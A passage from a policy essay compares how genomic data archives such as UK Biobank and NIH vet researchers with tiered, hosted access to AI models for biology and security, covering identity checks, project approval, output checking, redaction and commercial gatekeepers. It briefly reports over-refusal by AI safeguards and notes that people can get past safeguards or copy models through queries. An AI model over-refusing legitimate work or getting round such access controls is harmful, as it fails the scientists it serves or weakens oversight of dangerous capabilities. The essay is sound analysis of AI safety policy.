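| Output checking | Works by hand on a small scale | Possible only if software does most of the reading |
| Consent | Tells a committee which uses to allow | No equivalent |
| Tracing a leak | ID numbers can show which project a file came from | Poor, because advice carries no ID number |
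| Removing the sensitive part | Leaves most data useful | Can remove what a specialist needs |
| Control of the only source | Strong, because few datasets have a substitute | Weak if a rival model is nearly as good |
| A disinterested gatekeeper | Mixed | Weaker, because the developer sells access |

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which people use an AI system through a controlled interface instead of receiving a copy. He compared them to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen each order first. He wrote that a developer needs use controls, which determine who may use the system and for what, and controls that stop users from altering the system or rebuilding it without the restrictions. A data archive has equivalents of both, since it vets people and projects and forbids users to pass the files on.

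### Identity checks and institutional signatures

Identity checks carry over most easily because they concern the person requesting access, not what the person wants to use. An AI developer can check an identity card or institutional email address as well as a data archive can. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not automatically give anyone access to the model. Academic laboratories at US universities have a separate route with its own verification requirements.

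Requiring an institution's signature would also carry over to AI models, because a university has a reason to discipline an employee if its own access depends on the employee's conduct. UK Biobank used this leverage when it moved to close every project at two of the Chinese hospitals. An AI developer could suspend a whole university, though the threat is weaker if the university can quickly switch to another company's model.

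Vetting users through institutions suits biology better than computer security, where many skilled people work alone. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better AI tools than attackers have, suggests that independent hackers could qualify through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Most users would get a model that blocks requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. Authorised hackers and academics could make those requests, but their use would be logged more closely. A hacker's record in a bug bounty programme may be better evidence of good faith than a university post, but expulsion from a programme is a weaker penalty for misbehaviour than dismissal from a job.

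Shared accounts would be at least as much of a problem for AI as they were for UK Biobank. Someone who borrows an AI account only has to read the screen, without needing to get a file out as they would with a data account. A developer can watch for a sudden rise in queries, but eight people sharing one login may look like one busy scientist. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recognising users by how they type and move the cursor, which would require months of records on each person. Programs may also use borrowed accounts, and a few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting a tool and running basic checks on its users would make it harder for bots, including other AI models, to use it.

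### Approving a project or a topic

Project review works when a request has a defined scope. An epidemiologist who wants diabetes records to study kidney failure gives the committee a dataset, a question and consent terms to compare. A request for access to a general AI model has no such scope. In one week a virologist might ask the model to fix a script, summarise ten papers, draft a grant application and explain how a mutation helps a virus escape an antibody. Only the last request would interest a biosecurity reviewer, and the virologist may not have known when she applied for access that she would make it.

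With a general model, almost any question could fit almost any approved purpose. UK Biobank met a milder form of this problem with its exploratory projects. OpenAI asks organisations that want to use its general models for biology to describe their proposed uses. This should deter applicants who have no plausible use to describe, but a reviewer will not learn much from the descriptions about any one question.

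Project approval suits narrow tools better than general models. Carter and Butchello would require a specific project only for the riskiest biological tools, and only from people who want the whole model. A developer can also narrow a general model, as OpenAI did with its 2020 language model, GPT-3. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted proposed uses into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones, such as spam, and ones it would judge individually, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI did not want outside companies to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but it would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics. The outside company could keep the chatbot on topic by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss an election. OpenAI could then read the incoming prompts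 to check whether the company had kept to its plan.

That arrangement is close to OpenSAFELY's, where the submitted code shows what a researcher did with the records. The arrangement works because the product does one thing. A scientist who wants help with everything from statistics to grant writing would lose most of the benefit.

Approving a scientist for a topic may be a better compromise. *BioTIER* recommends that developers remove one category of dangerous content from training data, and that models refuse it to everyone except researchers testing whether the removal worked. Verified scientists could get access to another category, though a developer could limit which of them see content on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. A virologist might then be approved for influenza but not smallpox, and software could enforce the difference,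 much as it matches a dataset's consent labels to a researcher's purpose. But the software would have to recognise the topic from questions that may never name the virus, which is harder than reading a label.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes much broader categories, with access depending partly on whether users are learning, exploring or doing frontier work. These would be simple to administer but also easy to abuse, since a claim to be exploring is hard to disprove.

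### Hosted models and released weights

Hosting a model is like keeping data in a trusted research environment, while releasing its weights is like letting people download the data. Shevlane notes that a model is both a file, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. He compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms, and the developer can cancel it. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it after a US export control directive on 12 June and later restored it. It could not have withdrawn the model if people had already downloaded the weights.

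UK Biobank has found it hard to recall data even from institutions that signed contracts and gave their addresses. Recalling model weights would be harder for a developer that posted them on a public website, because it would have no contracts with the people who downloaded them and no way to contact them.

*MAIAM* summarises a scheme by the researcher Solaiman that runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to fully open models. Shevlane lists ways to keep some control over a model on a user's own computer. A developer can issue a licence key that expires, train the model to work well only with a secret key, or make it so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins it. Data archives have no widely used equivalent for a downloaded table. Shevlane still calls control over local copies of models "an uphill struggle", because the user owns the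 computer and the developer cannot see what happens on it.

The comparison between hosted models and closed data environments is flawed because a model's outputs can themselves be dangerous. A data environment keeps sensitive records inside and releases summaries, so it has done its job if no participant's record leaves. A hosted model keeps its weights inside, but the answers users pay for could help an attacker even if the weights are perfectly guarded.

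Limits on volume are more useful for hosted AI models than they would have been at UK Biobank. A user can try to copy a hosted model by training another model on its answers, and Shevlane notes that query quotas help to prevent this because copying takes so many answers. But a quota does not stop a user from getting one short, harmful answer.

Outsiders could still study a model hosted by its developer. Shevlane suggests that researchers could write tools to analyze the model's inner workings, which the developer would run before returning the results. OpenSAFELY handles patient records in the same way. Shevlane also suggests letting users retrain a hosted model for their own purposes, with the developer vetting each change. These arrangements would address some complaints about closed models, but they depend on the developer being willing to run other people's code on its most valuable asset.

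Shevlane proposes a shared service for small laboratories that cannot afford to host their own models. It would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. NTI and the advocates of data levels have since made similar proposals for biology.

### Checking the answers

UK Biobank estimated that checking exports by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff. It emailed 28,582 researchers when its platform closed, which implies one checker for about every 357 researchers. At that ratio, an AI developer with 10,000 vetted scientists would need about 28 checkers, which sounds affordable.

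The ratio is only a rough guide, because UK Biobank gave only a minimum and some of the researchers it emailed may rarely export anything. Most importantly, it depends on how often people need a check. A checker who works seven hours a day has a little over four hours a year for each of 357 people. If reading an AI answer takes one minute, that is enough for about 260 answers per person a year, or little more than one per working day. A scientist who relies on a model might ask it 20 questions a day. If every user did the same, the developer would need one checker for every 21 users, or about 476 for the 10,000, to read all the answers.

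Human reviewers could not check an AI model's answers before release in time. An OpenSAFELY user can study her results inside the environment while she waits for permission to take them out, whereas a user of an AI model has nothing to study until the answer appears. Reviewers who read answers after release can notice a pattern of misuse and close the account, but the user will already have the answers.

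UK Biobank reached a similar view about its own much smaller volume. Its tender notice, UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), calls manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible" for a resource whose users had published 5,000 papers in the past year. The planned software will score how much each file reveals and rate it red, amber or green. A separate program will score the researcher's credibility, which will determine how people review the amber files. UK Biobank valued the contract for both programs at £2 million, compared with the £4 million that 80 checkers might cost in a year.

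An AI developer could use the same design. Suppose software reads all 200,000 answers that 10,000 scientists receive in a day and marks 1% of them amber. If a person needs five minutes to check each amber answer, the 2,000 answers take 167 hours, or a day's work for 24 people. Software therefore makes checking possible, but the developer has to trust its judgment on the other 99%.

A credibility score would be risky to add. It would be least reliable in a case like the UK Biobank sales, because anyone using another person's account would be judged by the owner's score. Like other checks on reputation, it could also put newcomers at a disadvantage.

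People checking AI answers would also lack clear rules. In its publishing guidance, UK Biobank tells researchers to round small numbers to a base of at least five, and to have at least 100 participants behind each figure in an online results browser. These rules are crude, but two checkers will usually apply them the same way. Nobody has a comparable rule for an explanation of how a virus enters a cell, because the danger depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do.

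### Whom the rules protect

A data access committee protects study participants. It can refuse a project that goes beyond their consent without deciding whether the project is dangerous. Participants can also withdraw. UK Biobank offers three kinds of withdrawal, from no further contact to deletion of data and samples, and about 2,000 people have asked to leave completely.

Consent terms would not carry over to AI models, because the people whom access limits protect have signed no consent form and cannot withdraw. They include anyone who might catch an engineered virus or whose hospital might lose its computers to an attack. The developer therefore has to judge how dangerous a request is, rather than compare it with consent terms. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that research oversight committees answer such open questions inconsistently.

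The difference also affects who should decide. Participants can have a direct voice, and UK Biobank refers some applications to an advisory group of its volunteers. A government is the only obvious representative of everyone an attack might harm. *MAIAM* proposes that regulators run the tiers instead of developers. Shevlane suggests, more modestly, that governments set the rules and developers apply them, as shops do with age limits on alcohol. This would be easier to start because developers already have the customers and the software. But it would leave developers with most of the discretion, since deciding whether a biologist is legitimate takes more judgement than checking a customer's age.

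### Recognising a leak

UK Biobank could trace the files on sale by their participant ID numbers, but advice from an AI model carries no such number. A user can memorise it, rewrite it or pass it on in conversation. If investigators found a dangerous design, they might not know whether it came from a model, a textbook or a colleague. Developers could hide marks in biological sequences designed by a model, but editing the sequences can damage the marks.

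A developer that hosts its model has a record of every question users ask, which archives that let researchers download data lack. If Bryan Pesta had worked through a hosted model, NIH would have had his questions on file before he published anything. Investigators who already suspect someone could learn a great deal from such records.

Customers often want developers not to hold their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that will store business customers' data in cloud infrastructure the customers control, and says eligible customers can use the model with no data retention until that system is ready. A drug company has good reason to ask for this, since its questions would reveal what it is working on. But a developer that keeps no data cannot look back for misuse. Fable 5.1 is the public version, and a developer could still insist on keeping logs of vetted users'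 activity, as *Asymmetry by Design* proposes for security researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that software can flag unusual times, places and volumes of use without reading the content. That would catch a stolen account more readily than an insider who keeps to normal patterns of use.

### What redaction takes away

Removing patients' names from an archive doesn't hinder a study of diabetes, because the researcher doesn't need them. De-identification has therefore been worthwhile, despite its limits. Shevlane explains why it doesn't transfer well to AI. A hospital can disclose a blood pressure reading and withhold the patient's name, but knowledge of how to do something is harder to separate into safe and sensitive parts, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. He sees no level of knowledge that would let a user do only the beneficial things.

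He gives two early examples. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its 2019 model GPT-2 because it expected them to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at most other tasks. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code it needed to produce text because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

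Redaction has become more precise since then, but it still hinders specialists such as HIV researchers the most. A developer that offers only a redacted model therefore serves most scientists well, but not those who study the danger that prompted the redaction.

Developers increasingly leave knowledge in their models and control who can use it, as Anthropic does by lifting some of Fable 5's safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5. This allows finer distinctions than removing the knowledge would. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 will find flaws in software but will not write code to exploit them. The company says its newest security safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. It gives no starting figure, so the rate might have fallen from 50 in 1,000 to 20, or from 5 to 2.

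The drawback of this approach is that the public version of the model still contains the hazardous knowledge, which is protected only until somebody finds a way around the safeguards. Removing names from a data table, by contrast, removes them for everyone who opens the file.

### Rival models and interested gatekeepers

An applicant whom UK Biobank turns down cannot get its measurements of half a million volunteers elsewhere. Someone whom an AI developer turns down can try another company or download an open model, as the researcher who was refused an answer about saponin did. A refusal by an AI developer therefore does less harm to an honest scientist, but it also does less to stop an attacker. Vetting protects the public only to the extent that the restricted model is better at the dangerous task than anything available without vetting. A developer can measure that difference before deciding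 what to restrict.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if scientists controlled the data needed to retrain open models for harmful purposes, there would be less reason to worry about releasing the models. An archive can restrict new laboratory measurements through its usual committee and contract, without anyone having to recall model weights.

The other complication is that an AI developer earns more when its approved customers use the model more. UK Biobank also charges for access, and about 17% of the queries it receives in a normal week concern its contract or payments, but it is a charity whose board includes its funders. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that users send and $40 per million that the model returns. OpenAI has published prices for GPT-Rosalind since October 2026.

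A company that sells access to its models will not necessarily approve users too easily. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that fear of liability may make developers hesitate to give many people potentially harmful capabilities without explicit approval from policymakers. But a company that weighs liability against revenue might readily approve a large drug firm and refuse a small college whose subscription is not worth the risk. Outsiders could not detect this pattern without published refusal rates.

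Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. He also doubts that open release would spread power more fairly, because it lets each person use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. He adds that a technology can be easy to buy and still benefit some groups more than others, as handcuffs do the police. These are fair points against treating open release as the solution, but they don't justify letting a seller decide alone who gets access.

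Anthropic says it developed its access programme for biology in partnership with the US government, which has no sales target. However, some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected scientists abroad to distrust a platform run by the US government. Charitable status doesn't solve the problem either, since medConfidential complained about the lack of independent assessment at UK Biobank, which is a charity. An outside audit would help with both kinds of gatekeeper.

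### The case for using the data record

Most failures of controlled access came from the conduct of researchers and universities and had little to do with the genomic or health data itself. A researcher lent a login, an applicant described one project and carried out another, and universities failed to confirm that they had done what they promised. A company that offers vetted scientists a stronger AI model will deal with the same scientists and universities, and often the same contract offices, so it should expect the same behaviour. The archives have nearly two decades of experience with approved users, compared with only a few years for AI developers.

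The data regimes also offer a tested way to relax the rules. All of Us does not approve individual projects but compensates with a closed platform, and Carter and Butchello's framework applies the same reasoning to hosted tools. A hosted model allows very tight control because its operator can see each request and stop the next one, so a developer that keeps proper logs could reasonably approve scientists faster than NIH does.

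The archives' history also suggests that access is easier to loosen than to tighten. UK Biobank allowed downloads for twelve years and then spent years trying to move its users onto one platform. Had it started with a closed system, it could have loosened the rules at any time. AI developers can still start with a closed system for each new model. Shevlane gives another reason to start with stricter access, because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change when other technologies arrive.

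### The case against relying on it

The archives are best at managing careless users, such as those who exposed UK Biobank data on GitHub, for whom training, reminders and short suspensions are suitable. Tiered access to biological AI, however, exists mainly to stop the rare person who intends harm, and that person may have a real job, valid ID and a believable project. The closest parallel among the data archives' cases is the sellers on Xianyu, whom UK Biobank learned about from a stranger's email.

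A low rate of known violations, the usual measure of success, is therefore misleading for AI models. NIH found violations in about 0.1% of requests. At that rate, ten of 10,000 vetted AI users would break the rules. An archive can cope with ten violations such as unencrypted emails and late reports, but an AI developer would need to know whether any of the ten users was trying to make a weapon, and the violation rate doesn't measure that. Honest carelessness is less of a worry for AI, since a scientist who uses a hosted model has no file of weights to post by mistake.

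This argument weakens the case for copying the archives' penalties and statistics more than the case for vetting, because most people who might attempt an attack have no laboratory job, and creating a false identity takes effort. But it does mean that developers cannot cite the archives as evidence that vetting stops determined insiders.

The comparison also misleads about time. A genome identifies its owner for life, so an archive's controls remain useful for decades, however long each approval takes. Restrictions on an AI model stop being useful once freely available models can do the same things. If that takes a year, a scientist who waits six months for her university's lawyers to approve the contract loses half the period in which access gives her capabilities she couldn't get elsewhere. Contract delays that genomic researchers tolerate could therefore make an AI programme pointless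 for the people it is meant to serve.

Some developers spare approved users repeated waits by extending one approval to future models. OpenAI says eligible organisations will keep getting the latest GPT-Rosalind models as it releases them, and Anthropic says its verification programme for security teams covers future models. NIH's approvals, by contrast, last a year and cover one project. Yearly renewal is tedious, but it limits how long a mistaken approval can last. When an approval also covers future models, a developer's mistake gives the wrong person access to each stronger model as it comes out, until somebody notices.
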